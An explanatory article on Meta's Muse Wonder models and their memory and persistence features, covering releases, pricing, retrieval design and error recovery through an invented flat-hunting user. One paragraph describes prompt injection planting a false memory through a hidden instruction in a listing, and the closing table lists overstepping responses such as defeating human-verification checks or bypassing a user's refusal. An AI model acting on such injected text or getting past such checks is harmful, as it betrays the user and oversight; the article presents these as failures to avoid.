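# Active Memory and Active Focus in Meta's Muse Wonder models

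## What Meta released and where the two features are found

Active Memory and Active Focus are Meta's names for two abilities of Muse Wonder, a series of AI models that the company released on 12 October 2026. Active Memory carries information about a user from one conversation to the next and retrieves what the current task needs. With Active Focus, the model keeps working towards a hard goal after a setback by trying other approaches and adapting to new information.

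Both definitions come from Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the research post that accompanied the release. Meta's press release of the same day, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, added recovery from errors to the description of Active Focus. Meta also counts asking the user to clarify an unclear request and checking in before an important action as part of Active Focus. Neither name has an established technical meaning outside Meta. Keverenge's *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) relayed the company's descriptions on launch day, and The Rundown University's how-to guide *Muse Wonder* (2026), published the same day, advised readers to treat them as claims about capability.

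### Some basic terms

Muse Wonder is a large language model, a program that reads text and produces more of it one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a word. A model's context window is the amount of text it can read at once. *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the Muse Wonder models have a window of one million tokens, which is very roughly 750,000 English words. Even a window of that size does not give a model memory by itself, because it starts out empty in each new conversation unless software puts earlier material into it.

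An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to work towards a user's goal over many steps. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and limits. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. On agent tasks, the score depends on the harness as well as the model.

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of general data, then post-train it to shape how it behaves on tasks. One common post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, the attempts are scored, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Meta credits the Muse Wonder models to work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and says it trained them on varied, long-running tasks to help them keep making progress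 through repeated rounds of testing and revision.

### Models and products with similar names

Meta uses the name "Muse" for almost everything it now makes in AI, so its models and products are easy to confuse. Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full are models, and Full is the stronger of the two. Muse Spark is the older, cheaper family of models and had reached version 1.3 by the time Muse Wonder came out. According to Le Recul's *Muse Wonder* (2026), a French analysis of the launch documents, both Muse Wonder models accept text, images, video and sound but answer only in text.

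People reach these models through four products:

- Muse, with no second word, is a personal agent for consumers. It has its own app and also works inside WhatsApp.
- Muse Code is a coding agent that programmers run from a terminal, the window in which they type commands to a computer.
- Meta AI is the company's general assistant, with its own website and app.
- The Meta Model API is a service for developers, whose own programs send text to a model and receive its answer. Developers pay by the token.

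Someone who talks to Muse is therefore not necessarily talking to Muse Wonder. The agent ran on Muse Spark when it launched in September. The Rundown University also warns buyers that the Muse app and Muse Code have separate subscription plans, and that either plan may not cover every product with Muse in its name.

Meta presents the two features as abilities of the models, but its products already did something similar. When Meta (2026) introduced the Muse agent, a month before Muse Wonder, it said the agent acts on details a person has mentioned only once. For example, Muse would recall friends' dietary restrictions before sending invitations to a dinner party. Android Authority also noted at the time that Muse had a memory, as similar agents do. The agent kept working on longer tasks after people closed the app. For developers, Meta advertised Muse Spark 1.3 as a model that "tracks context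 and prior results" and asks for input when it needs some. So the October names are best read as a claim that a new model does these things better.

### The sequence of releases

Meta developed the Muse models after restarting its AI work. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts that Meta's Llama 4 models had a lukewarm reception in April 2025 and that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, was unhappy with the direction of the work. Zuckerberg brought in Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of Scale AI, to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

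The group released its first product, Muse Spark, in April 2026. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it as Meta's first AI model in a year and a break with the Llama strategy, because Meta had let others download the Llama models but kept this one closed. Muse Spark was free in Meta AI, but only selected partners could try it through an API. It could read up to 262,000 tokens at once. It led on some health benchmarks and some that mix text with images, but it fell short in coding and agent work, the two areas where Meta later made its largest claims for Muse Wonder.

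An improved version, Muse Spark 1.1, was in public preview by 9 July, when Weiss (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had promised "aggressive pricing" against OpenAI and Anthropic. It was also the first model on the new Model API, according to another DeepLearning.AI article, *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Muse Code, a coding agent running on Muse Spark 1.2, followed on 5 August, according to *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent* (Campbell, 2026). It began as a beta for macOS and Linux.

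Meta launched the Muse agent in the United States on 8 September, on iPhones, Android phones and the web. People downloaded the app more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks, according to Sensor Tower figures that Witman cites. Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October. In early November, Muse and Meta AI gained specialized models that Meta had trained using Muse Wonder.

### Who could use what, and at what price

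At launch developers could use Muse Wonder through the Model API or Muse Code. Muse Wonder Full was available only in Muse Code, and only on the two most expensive plans. Consumers got neither model on the first day: Meta promised that Muse Wonder would "soon" power parts of the Muse agent, for paying subscribers first. Le Recul collected the launch prices:

| Way in | Price | Access to the Muse Wonder models |
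|---|---|---|
| Meta Model API | $4 per million input tokens, $0.20 if cached; $20 per million output tokens | Muse Wonder |
| Muse Code, Everyday Usage | $5 a month | Muse Wonder |
| Muse Code, High Usage | $15 a month | Muse Wonder, with five times the usage |
| Muse Code, Power Usage | $50 a month | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, with twenty times the usage |
| Muse Code, Maximum Usage | $200 a month | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, with eighty times the usage |
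| Muse app | Free, $20 or $100 a month | Muse Wonder "soon", subscribers first |

A model receives input tokens and generates output tokens. On the same service, Muse Spark 1.3 costs $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, so Muse Wonder costs about three times as much for input and nearly five times as much for output. The Rundown University calculates that a request with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs 18 cents with Muse Wonder and under 5 cents with Muse Spark.

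Agents cost much more to run because the model rereads the whole task history at every step. If a task takes 50 steps and the history stays at 100,000 tokens, the model reads five million tokens, which would cost $20 at the full rate. The total falls to about $1.38 if everything after the first step is charged at the cached rate, which applies to text the service has already processed in an earlier request. Memory and persistence both increase token use, since retrieved facts about a user are extra input and each new attempt at a problem adds another round of reading and writing.

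Muse Wonder Full has no per-token price, so developers who want the stronger model have to use it inside Muse Code, Meta's own harness. Subscriptions run by default in what Meta calls Contributor mode, which lets the company train its models on what subscribers submit and the answers they get, but subscribers can change this setting. The idea dates from the first days of Muse Code, when Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026) listed a Contributor rate of $0.10 per million input tokens beside the standard $1.25.

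Cost probably also explains why Meta planned to offer Muse Wonder to subscribers first. The free version of Muse came with up to 100 million tokens a week, according to Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, a podcast interview by the journalist Alex Heath. A developer would pay $125 to have Muse Spark 1.3 read that much text, and $400 for Muse Wonder. These are list prices, not Meta's own costs, but the gap suggests how much more expensive it would be to offer the larger model free to millions of people. In the launch post, Meta said it would instead use Muse Wonder to develop specialized models that it could bring to everyone using Muse.

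On 9 November 2026 Meta added Muse Ember, a much cheaper model for repetitive agent work. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026) gives a price of 50 cents per million output tokens, a fortieth of Muse Wonder's, with higher rates for requests above 200,000 input tokens. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026), dated 7 December, announced the agent's launch in the European Union. Meta seems not to have released Muse Wonder Full more widely, since news coverage from 10 November onwards records no such release. That leaves the $50 Muse Code plan as the cheapest way to use it.

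### Why memory and persistence came first

Meta describes Muse Wonder as a step towards "personal superintelligence". Zuckerberg told Sources that the ambition is to give every person a capable agent that understands their goals and "can just work on their behalf 24/7". This is a more everyday goal than the term suggests, since most writing about AI uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

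That description implies both features. An agent can serve a person's goals only if it has some record of them, and it can work around the clock only if it does not stop at the first obstacle. Meta calls reliable memory one of the most critical steps towards useful agents, and adds that using the remembered context to complete a task takes sustained effort. The jobs Meta advertises for the Muse agent also fit these features, since selling a car for more money or getting a bill lowered can take days of messages, and the other side has good reason to refuse at first.

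Meta also has a commercial motive. Zuckerberg expects Muse to pay for itself partly through "a very small cut" of the transactions it carries out, so Meta would earn nothing from a purchase the agent abandons halfway or a booking the user cancels because the agent forgot a constraint.

A personal agent also needs memory that a coding agent can often do without. A coding agent can reread the project files, which hold much of the information it needs, but people don't usually keep similar files about their friends. If a user mentioned a friend's allergy once, three weeks ago, in a conversation about something else, the agent can take it into account when planning a dinner only if the system stored it then and retrieves it now.

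## How Active Memory works

Meta describes Active Memory in three sentences of its launch post. It defines the feature as "carrying important context about you across conversations" and looking up whichever details the task at hand calls for. A fact about the user must therefore outlast the conversation in which it came up, and the model must find it when it becomes relevant, even if the user does not refer to it. The retrieval is presumably what makes the memory "active", since Meta writes that models must "recognize when earlier information becomes relevant".

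### What Meta has disclosed

In those three sentences, Meta does not say where or in what form it stores memories, what triggers a search, or what happens when two memories conflict.

Other sources narrow the possibilities only a little. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the Muse agent runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, in Meta's cloud. Meta could store a user's memories there as ordinary files, or equally in a central database. On launch day Zuckerberg told the podcast Cheeky Pint that Meta is "training the models end-to-end to be good personal agents". If that training includes tasks that depend on earlier conversations, the models may have learned when to look things up, though this is an inference from a general remark. The model card, Meta's technical report on the release, includes a score on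 a memory test called MemoryBench. The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026) points out that Meta built the test itself and did not say how many items it has.

Developers who send text directly to Muse Wonder through the Model API probably get no memory. In August 2026, two months before Muse Wonder came out, the menu of Meta's developer documentation, which includes Meta's *Models*, listed capabilities such as tool calling, file handling and prompt caching, but not memory. The API seems to have worked much the same way since, because developers can move from Muse Spark to Muse Wonder by changing only the model's ID, according to PyTorchKR's *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean machine-learning forum.

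Meta's code examples call the service through OpenAI's software library, so OpenAI's documentation is a reasonable guide to how the service behaves. OpenAI's developer page *Conversation state* describes each text request as "independent and stateless". The model receives only what the request contains, so a developer who wants it to take account of earlier messages has to send them again.

Some services resend the conversation history for the developer. In one that EmbeddedLLM documents, a gateway stores the conversation in a database. The developer sends only the new message and the ID of the last response, and the gateway rebuilds the full history and passes it to the model. Meta's Responses API is the same type of interface and may work similarly. This method only continues a single conversation and does not retrieve a fact from a different one three weeks earlier.

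Prompt caching and training on users' data are easy to mistake for memory. Prompt caching makes repeated text cheaper, but the developer still has to send the text. Training on users' data could in principle put facts into a later model, but Muse Wonder's API runs only in Standard mode, and PyTorchKR reports that Meta does not train on prompts or answers in that mode.

*Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, a systems-analysis.ru wiki article about the older family of models, warns against assuming that the API model can do everything the consumer assistant can, since separate components may supply functions such as memory. The same caution applies to Muse Wonder.

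### Why the model can't just reread everything

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. They normally stay the same between conversations, and every user is served by the same weights. In the programme note for its workshop *Agents that remember* (2026), Anthropic told developers, "Every time you close a session, your agent loses everything it learned". Notes on that workshop, jc-aiwiki's *agents that remember managed agents memory stores dreaming*, describe the presenter telling an agent something in one session, then opening a second session in which the agent has no access to it.

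The simplest remedy would be to put every past conversation into the context window. Muse Wonder's context window holds 1,048,576 tokens, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

A regular user who has five conversations a day of 3,000 tokens each would accumulate 15,000 tokens a day, or about 5.5 million a year, which is more than five times what the context window holds. The window would be full after 70 days, leaving no room for the web pages, emails and search results that the agent has to read for the task itself.

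Cost is a second obstacle. At the input rates that The Rundown University lists, filling the window once costs about $4.19 without caching. The table applies these rates to a user who starts five conversations a day for a year, counting only one reading at the start of each.

| What the model reads first | Tokens | Cost per conversation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full window, uncached | 1,048,576 | $4.19 | about $7,650 |
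| A full window, all of it cached | 1,048,576 | $0.21 | about $380 |
| A selection of saved notes, uncached | 2,000 | $0.008 | about $15 |

The cached figure is a best case, because services usually keep cached text for only a limited time. Tasks with many steps multiply all three figures.

Long context windows have an advantage over retrieval because no information is missed through a failed search. Meta's models have also become much better at using them. On a test of finding information in a one-million-token context, the score rose from 55.5 to 98.1 with Muse Spark 1.3, according to the headline of an earlier forum post that PyTorchKR links to. In someone's first few weeks with an agent, rereading the full history might even be more reliable than retrieval, though expensive. But a full history contains outdated facts alongside current ones, and the model has to tell them apart.

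In practice the two methods work together. A large window lets the harness retrieve more notes, since even 20,000 tokens of them cost only 8 cents.

### The usual design, step by step

Agents with memory usually choose what to save, store it outside the model, notice when a later task needs it, retrieve it, check that it is still accurate, and use it. Meta has not confirmed that its products work this way, but its definition of Active Memory fits this design.

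An invented example illustrates each step. In March, during a conversation about monthly spending, a user called Ines tells her agent that she can pay up to $1,800 in rent. In April, while looking for a vet, she mentions her dog. In October she writes, "Find me a two-bedroom flat near my office," without mentioning her budget or the dog.

**Saving.** The model can save a fact during a conversation by calling a tool that writes a note, or a separate job can extract facts from the finished transcript. Most of what people say to an agent is not worth saving. The best details to save are ones that will affect later tasks and that the agent cannot look up elsewhere. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that Muse coaches him in martial arts between rounds, and that he keeps reminding it that the break lasts only 60 seconds. The agent should save the length of the break but not most comments about a particular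 round. In Ines's case, the agent saves the rent limit, the date, and the fact that she stated the limit herself.

The harness stores the note in a file or a database outside the model. PyTorchKR's *OptMem* (2026) describes the arrangement most makers of coding agents use. Software cuts conversations into pieces, turns each piece into an embedding and puts the embeddings in a database built for searching them. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts on similar subjects get similar lists.

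When Ines asks for a flat, something has to trigger a search of the memory store. Some harnesses search automatically whenever a message arrives. In others, the model starts the search by calling a search tool, just as it would call a tool to open a web page. The second arrangement is more flexible, but it depends on the model treating the request as incomplete. "Find me a two-bedroom flat" doesn't mention money, but flat searches generally need a rent limit, so the model has to search the store for one.

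**Retrieving.** The harness turns the search text into an embedding too, and compares it with every stored note. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a query *q* and a note *m* it is

similarity(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖)

where the top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the length of the lists. A score near 1 means that the two texts are close in meaning, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. If the harness searches with Ines's own sentence, the scores might look like this:

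| Note in the store | Month | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's sister is looking for a studio flat under $1,100 | June | 0.78 |
| Ines's office moved to Harbor Street | May | 0.61 |
| Ines can pay up to $1,800 a month in rent | March | 0.47 |
| Ines has a dog | April | 0.31 |
| Ines cancelled her dog-food delivery | August | 0.24 |

A harness that returns the two best matches would supply the office address but miss the rent limit, because the second match would be the sister's search, which isn't useful. The agent does better if the model itself writes several searches, such as "rent budget", "office address" and "pets and people in the household". Together, these should return the four notes that matter.

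**Checking.** The rent limit is seven months old, but it is still correct, and nothing in the store contradicts it. The agent can use it without asking Ines, as long as it mentions the figure in its answer so that she can correct it. The note about the dog was true when the agent saved it in April, but a food delivery cancelled in August may mean that the dog has gone, or only that Ines changed shops. The agent can't tell which from the store, so it asks her. Ines replies that the dog has lived with her brother since the summer. The April note is stale information, meaning something about a user that was once true and no longer is.

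How much checking a memory needs depends on how quickly the fact can change and how much a mistake would matter. A date of birth does not change, a budget may change once a year, and "I'm on the train" is out of date within hours. It is worth asking the user one short question to get the terms of a flat search right, but an agent that asked about every note would be little more useful than one with no memory.

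**Using.** The harness places the selected notes in the context window with Ines's request. The agent searches for two-bedroom flats near Harbor Street for up to $1,800, with no pet requirement. It also replaces the stored note "Ines has a dog" with a dated note that the dog now lives with her brother, so that it doesn't rely on the outdated information next time.

### Three ways it goes wrong

If the agent does not retrieve the rent limit, it offers Ines flats at $2,400 a month. She notices at once and probably concludes that it has forgotten what she told it. The agent may never have saved the figure, the model may never have started a search, or the search may have ranked the note too low. A user cannot tell these failures apart. PyTorchKR notes that people cannot easily see what a search by embeddings has fetched, so developers can find it hard too.

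Retrieving something irrelevant can be worse than retrieving nothing. The note about the sister's flat scored highest in the example because it is about looking for a flat. Similarity measures whether two texts share a subject, which is weak evidence that a fact applies to the person and the task. An agent that took $1,100 as Ines's limit would discard nearly every suitable flat. Even when irrelevant notes do no direct harm, they add tokens to every step of the task.

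Errors caused by stale information are the hardest of these to catch, because the result looks careful. Suppose that 40 flats near the office meet Ines's budget and 9 of them accept dogs. An agent that relies on the April note shows her only those 9. They are all reasonable, and she may even be pleased that the agent considered the dog, but she has no way of knowing about the other 31. Better retrieval does not help and can make matters worse, since an agent that finds more old notes also finds more outdated ones.

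In November 2026 Anthropic published *The components of agent memory*, a set of experiments with agents on tasks that ranged from database queries to playing Pokémon Red. PyTorchKR's summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), reports that old records and unverified guesses interfered with later work. An agent can mistake a saved guess for a fact. If the agent had guessed from the conversation about the vet that Ines's dog was large, and saved this without marking it as a guess, it would have had no reason to doubt it in later sessions.

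Outsiders can also plant false memories through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems*, a summary of an Anthropic talk, lists this danger alongside stale and wrongly written notes. A dishonest flat listing could contain a hidden instruction to record that Ines has approved paying deposits by bank transfer. Because the agent would keep this record after the conversation ended, the trick could also affect her next flat search. Anthropic keeps every version of a memory so that developers can undo a bad change, which limits the damage once somebody notices it.

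### Designs that try to prevent these errors

Much of the recent work on agent memory is about how to organize stored information. In its experiments, Anthropic distinguishes four kinds of material: complete transcripts, selected notes, a wiki arranged by topic, and a few facts that the agent reads at the start of every session. Transcripts are long, so finding the relevant passage takes work. Short notes are quick to read, but, as PyTorchKR explains, an agent that relies on them alone may carry a misunderstanding from one task to the next. Facts loaded at the start can't be missed in a search, but there is room for only a few.

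A wiki is a set of linked pages that the model writes and updates. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a version, which it credits to Karpathy, with the original sources at the bottom, the wiki above them, and a file of rules for maintaining the wiki. The agent can read the sources but never changes them, so it can check a page against what the user said. In Ines's case, a page on housing could link her rent limit, her office and her household, so a single search would find all three.

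OptMem, a small open project by the programmer Victor Taelin, uses no embeddings. It keeps a plain text log and builds a tree of summaries on top. Each first-level summary merges two neighbouring entries, each summary at the next level merges two of those, and so on, so 1,024 entries need ten levels. Recent memories stay word for word while older ones are condensed. According to PyTorchKR, this helps at the start of a session, when a similarity search gives no overall picture of what has happened so far. The drawback is that a single figure from months ago, such as Ines's rent limit, may be missing from the upper summaries. The exact words remain in the log, but the agent has to go down the tree to find them.

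Other systems correct stored memories between conversations. Anthropic offers developers a job called a dream, which takes a memory store and up to 100 past sessions. The model checks the stored notes, removes duplicates, looks for patterns in the transcripts and writes the result to a new store, leaving the old one unchanged. A job like this could have connected Ines's dog with the cancelled delivery in August and marked the note as doubtful two months before she started looking for a flat.

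The measured gains from better organization are modest so far. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 answered 25 questions about company documents. It met 61% of the grading criteria with a wiki and search together, and 53% with search alone. Because the test was small and used one model, chance could explain part of the difference. On another task, where a single document usually held the answer, the wiki had no clear benefit, and building and maintaining it took extra computing. PyTorchKR also warns against combining the experiments into one ranking of memory designs, since the models, data and scoring differed. If the pattern holds for personal agents, a wiki should help most with requests like Ines's, which depend on facts from several conversations.

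After each task, the research agent Memento saves the question, the plan it followed and whether the plan succeeded. When a new task arrives, it finds similar cases and adds them to the prompt, without changing the language model's weights. According to PyTorchKR's *Memento* (2026), the whole system scored 79.4% on the test questions of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools. The stored cases alone added a modest 3.7 to 6.7 points on F1, a measure that penalizes both missing and superfluous parts of an answer.

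Memento also checks whether a plan succeeded by comparing the result with a known correct answer, which a personal agent rarely has. Ines may not know whether the search went well until after she moves in, and she may never tell the agent.

### What training can improve

Several of the six steps depend on ordinary software as well as on the model. The table shows how the work usually divides.

| Step | What training can improve | What the harness supplies |
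|---|---|---|
| Save | Picking out facts that will matter later, and marking guesses as guesses | A tool for writing notes, or a job that processes finished conversations |
| Store | Very little | Storage space, separation between users, old versions |
| Notice | Searching when a request leaves something out | A search tool, or an automatic search on each message |
| Retrieve | Writing good search terms | The index, the ranking and a limit on how much text comes back |
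| Check | Weighing dates and contradictions, and knowing when to ask | Dates and sources attached to each note, and access to the transcripts |
| Use | Keeping to a remembered constraint throughout a long task | Room for the notes in the context window |

Reinforcement learning suits the skills in the middle column. A developer could mention a fact in one simulated conversation, add dozens of unrelated conversations, and then set a task that the model can complete well only by finding that fact. Some tasks should involve facts that have since changed, so that the model loses points for repeating an old note. Others should need no memory, or the model may learn to search constantly. Meta has not described training like this, but "actively retrieving" relevant details is the sort of behaviour it would produce.

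Developers can also train the retrieval software separately, without changing the language model. The published version of Memento includes a small classifier, trained in advance on collected data, that helps select past cases. PyTorchKR notes that this is simpler than the research paper's method, which keeps improving the selection while the agent works.

Instructions in the harness also affect how well a model uses memory. According to jc-aiwiki, a developer using Anthropic's system can attach a prompt to a memory store that tells the agent what to read or write, such as to concentrate on long-term investment decisions. In Anthropic's experiments, the benefit of memory varied with the model and its instructions. A developer who pays for Muse Wonder by the token gets whatever memory ability Meta's training produced, but has to build the store, the search and the system for dating notes.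 The same model could therefore remember well in Muse but badly in another developer's program.

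## How Active Focus works

Most long tasks go wrong at some point, even when the agent has retrieved the right facts about the user. Active Focus is Meta's name for continuing despite these problems by "trying alternative approaches, working through blockers, and adapting to new information". It also covers asking clarifying questions and checking in before important actions.

Other descriptions of the feature often omit that second half. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, mentions only the different approaches and the new information. Keverenge mentions the check-ins but not the clarifying questions. The omission changes the meaning, because a model with only the first half of Active Focus would keep working when it should ask a question.

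The definition gives no rule for which actions are important or how long the model should keep trying, and it doesn't mention giving up. Meta's remark about training both models on "diverse, long-running tasks" is in the post's passage on coding, not the one on Active Focus. Meta measures the ability with two benchmarks, FocusBench and SWE-Marathon.

### How Meta tested and trained the Muse agent

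Alexandr Wang told the podcaster David Senra in more detail how Meta worked on the Muse agent, which ran on the older Muse Spark 1.3. *汪滔交底：Muse是玩龙虾玩出来的* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, dates the interview's release to 11 October, the day before Muse Wonder came out. 虎嗅网's *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026) gives a Chinese translation.

Wang's team built a prototype in one or two weeks in February 2026. It sometimes delighted the people who tried it, but it usually worked badly and often broke. Wang thinks that OpenClaw, a personal agent that became popular early that year, lost many of its users for the same reason. The team spent the next seven months on reliability. It listed more than a hundred behaviours and abilities that an ideal personal agent would have in a table, built a test for each one, and worked out how to train the model on it. At every review, the team looked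 for the weakest entries.

Each ability had a minimum score for launch and a higher score that counted as good. Many versions of the model passed about eighty of the tests and failed about twenty, which Wang did not consider good enough. A specially trained Muse Spark 1.3 was the first version to pass them all. Requiring a pass on every test makes sense for an agent, because a long task draws on many abilities and one weak ability can spoil it.

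Meta also gave different versions to different users and compared the results. According to 虎嗅网, Wang said the experience was extremely sensitive to the quality of the model, including whether it finished tasks reliably, communicated clearly, and came back to the user when it needed guidance. This is close to the later definition of Active Focus, so Meta was probably training for this behaviour well before naming it. The scores in the table were good, but 字母榜 mentions a New York Times report that Zuckerberg personally decided to launch Muse despite security risks.

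A list of a hundred abilities can't cover everything that might go wrong on the open web, so it matters how well the training carries over to new situations. Meta compared scores on the kinds of task it had targeted in post-training with scores on kinds it had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than expected from the trend for Muse Spark 1.3. This is encouraging for Active Focus, but the comparison didn't measure recovery from setbacks separately.

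### From one attempt to the next

Agents that use tools generally work in a loop. They take an action, read the result and use it to choose the next action. When the result is not what the task needs, the agent has to work out why, then change its approach, ask the user or stop. Meta has not described Muse Wonder's version of this loop.

Suppose Ines, the invented user looking for a flat, picks three from the agent's list and writes, "Arrange viewings of all three this week."

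The link to the flat on Mill Lane gives a "page not found" error. The site may be down, the agency may have moved the listing, or someone may already have rented the flat. The agent opens the site's home page, which loads, so the site isn't down. It then searches for the address, finds the listing under a new link and books a viewing for Wednesday at six.

The booking form for the flat on Quay Road accepts Ines's details and displays "Thank you". A careless agent would report the viewing as booked, but a better one checks for a confirmation email and writes to the agency when none has arrived after an hour. The agency replies that its form has been out of order all week and offers a viewing on Thursday.

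The agency for the flat on Orchard Row wants a copy of Ines's passport before it will arrange a viewing. The agent has access to a scan in her files, but she has never agreed to share it, so the agent asks her. She says no. The agent asks the agency to make an exception, and when the agency refuses, the agent stops. It tells Ines that it has booked two viewings and why it could not book the last one.

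The other steps depend on the diagnosis. If the agent had assumed the Mill Lane flat was gone, it would have dropped a suitable home because of a broken link. If it had treated the passport requirement as a technical fault, it might have spent an hour looking for a way around the form. Error messages often don't distinguish between such cases, so a good agent runs a quick check, like opening the home page, before it settles on an explanation.

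The agent also needs a record of what it has already tried, so Active Focus would depend partly on good memory. Failed attempts stay in the context window during a short task, but in a task that lasts for days, the harness may summarize the history to save space. If the summary leaves out a failed attempt, the agent is likely to repeat it.

Zuckerberg's martial-arts coaching is a real example of adaptation. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that Muse pulls still images from the video of a training session and seems to have worked out that method by itself. But its feedback took 30 seconds, half of the break between rounds. Zuckerberg noticed that this was too slow and kept telling it to "optimize yourself". In response, the agent writes and revises its own image-processing software.

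### Why recovery matters on long tasks

Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and any mistake it doesn't repair ruins the task, it has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finishing a 50-step task without repairs. If it repairs half of its mistakes, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 2% to 1%, and its chance of finishing rises to about 61% (0.99⁵⁰).

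In general, for a task of *n* steps with an error rate *e* and a share *r* of errors repaired,

P(finish) = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

The table keeps the error rate at 2% and varies the other two.

| Length of task | No repairs | Half of errors repaired | 90% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 50 steps | 36% | 61% | 90% |
| 200 steps | 2% | 13% | 67% |

Recovering from errors helps modestly on a ten-step task, but an agent that can't recover almost never finishes a 200-step task. Repairing half of all errors has the same effect as making half as many, so a developer can improve performance on long tasks by making the model either more accurate or better at noticing and correcting its mistakes.

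An agent can only repair errors it notices, so the share it repairs is the share it notices multiplied by the share of those it fixes. If it notices 80% of its errors and fixes 60% of those, it repairs 48% of the total. This is why the silent failure of the Quay Road form was more dangerous in Ines's case than the broken link. An agent could be excellent at finding alternatives and still miss that booking, because nothing prompted it to look for one.

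The formula simplifies real tasks, where some mistakes do no harm, others cause more mistakes later, and repairs take extra steps that can also go wrong. It also treats every step as equally risky, although sending a payment is riskier than opening a page. The percentages are therefore only illustrations, but the advantage of recovery grows with the length of the task.

### Repeating a method and changing it

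Persistence helps only if the next attempt has a reasonable chance of working. Suppose a website rejects a booking, and there is a 20% chance that the cause is temporary, such as an overloaded server. If it is temporary, each retry works half the time. Otherwise, the same method will never work.

The first retry then has a 10% chance of success. If it fails, a lasting cause becomes more likely, and the chance for the next retry drops to under 6%, then to about 3%. The total chance of success from repeating the method can't exceed 20%, however many times the agent tries. Suppose that other methods, such as emailing the agency or using a different booking site, each have an independent 30% chance of working.

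| What the agent does with four more attempts | Chance that one of them works |
|---|---|
| Repeats the same method four times | 19% |
| Retries once, then uses three different methods | 69% |
| Uses four different methods | 76% |

A single retry can still be worthwhile, because it may take one step where a new method takes ten. If that retry fails, the agent should nearly always change something.

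The alternatives also must not share a cause of failure. Three booking sites that all send requests to the same agency's broken system count as one method. If there is a 50% chance that a shared cause blocks all four methods, the 76% in the table falls to 38%. An agent that has diagnosed the shared cause can skip the methods it blocks.

At some point further attempts aren't worth making. At Muse Wonder's launch prices, a step that rereads 100,000 cached tokens and writes 500 new ones costs about three cents, so thirty fruitless steps cost about 90 cents. For many tasks that is little money, so cost alone will not stop an agent soon enough. The delay may matter more. If the agent spends two days trying to book a viewing and then reports that it failed, Ines has lost two days in which she could have phoned the agency herself.

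### How training can teach recovery

This description draws on general knowledge about training agents, not on Meta's disclosures. Pretraining data contains relatively few examples of recovering from mistakes, because people usually publish the finished program or final answer and leave out the failed attempts. Developers can partly fill this gap by training the model to imitate worked examples that include a mistake, a diagnosis and a correction.

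Reinforcement learning goes further because the model learns from its own mistakes. The developer builds simulated websites, inboxes and software projects with obstacles in them. A link might lead nowhere, a tool might return an error on its first use, or a price might change halfway through the task. A program or another model scores the final result of each attempt.

In one common approach, the training compares each attempt with the average for that task:

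*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − *R̄*

Here *R*ᵢ is the score of one attempt and *R̄* is the average score of all attempts. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a task with a broken tool, and 4 succeed. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. Each successful attempt gets +0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25. Training then makes the text and actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If the model switched to another tool in most of the successful attempts but kept repeating the first command in the failed ones, it becomes more likely to switch.

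The task has to be the right difficulty. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing about which came closest. The same happens if all 16 succeed. Long tasks make this harder, because a model that often fails early gets little practice with the later steps. Developers can award partial scores for intermediate goals, or start some attempts from the middle of a task.

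Another difficulty is working out which actions contributed to success. A successful attempt may include 50 actions, of which 10 were pointless, and a single final score rewards them all equally. Across thousands of attempts, pointless actions appear in failures about as often as in successes, so their effects on training tend to cancel out. Running that many attempts takes a lot of computation, and long tasks are slow to run, which is one reason training models to work for hours is expensive.

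### Obstacles an agent should respect

How an agent should respond to an obstacle depends on whether it is a fault in the tools or somebody's decision. The agent has good reason to get around a broken link, but it should not treat a refusal from its user the same way, even though both block its next planned step.

| Obstacle | Reasonable response | Going too far |
|---|---|---|
| A listing has moved to a new address | Search the site for the flat | Inventing details of the flat when the search finds nothing |
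| The booking form fails | Retry once, then email the agency | Submitting the form hundreds of times |
| Ines refuses to share her passport | Ask for an exception, then stop | Uploading a blank page to get past the form |
| A site requires proof that the visitor is human | Hand that step to Ines | Looking for a way to defeat the check |
| Ines wants a Sunday viewing and the agency opens only on weekdays | Explain the conflict and offer other times | Recording a Sunday viewing that nobody agreed to |

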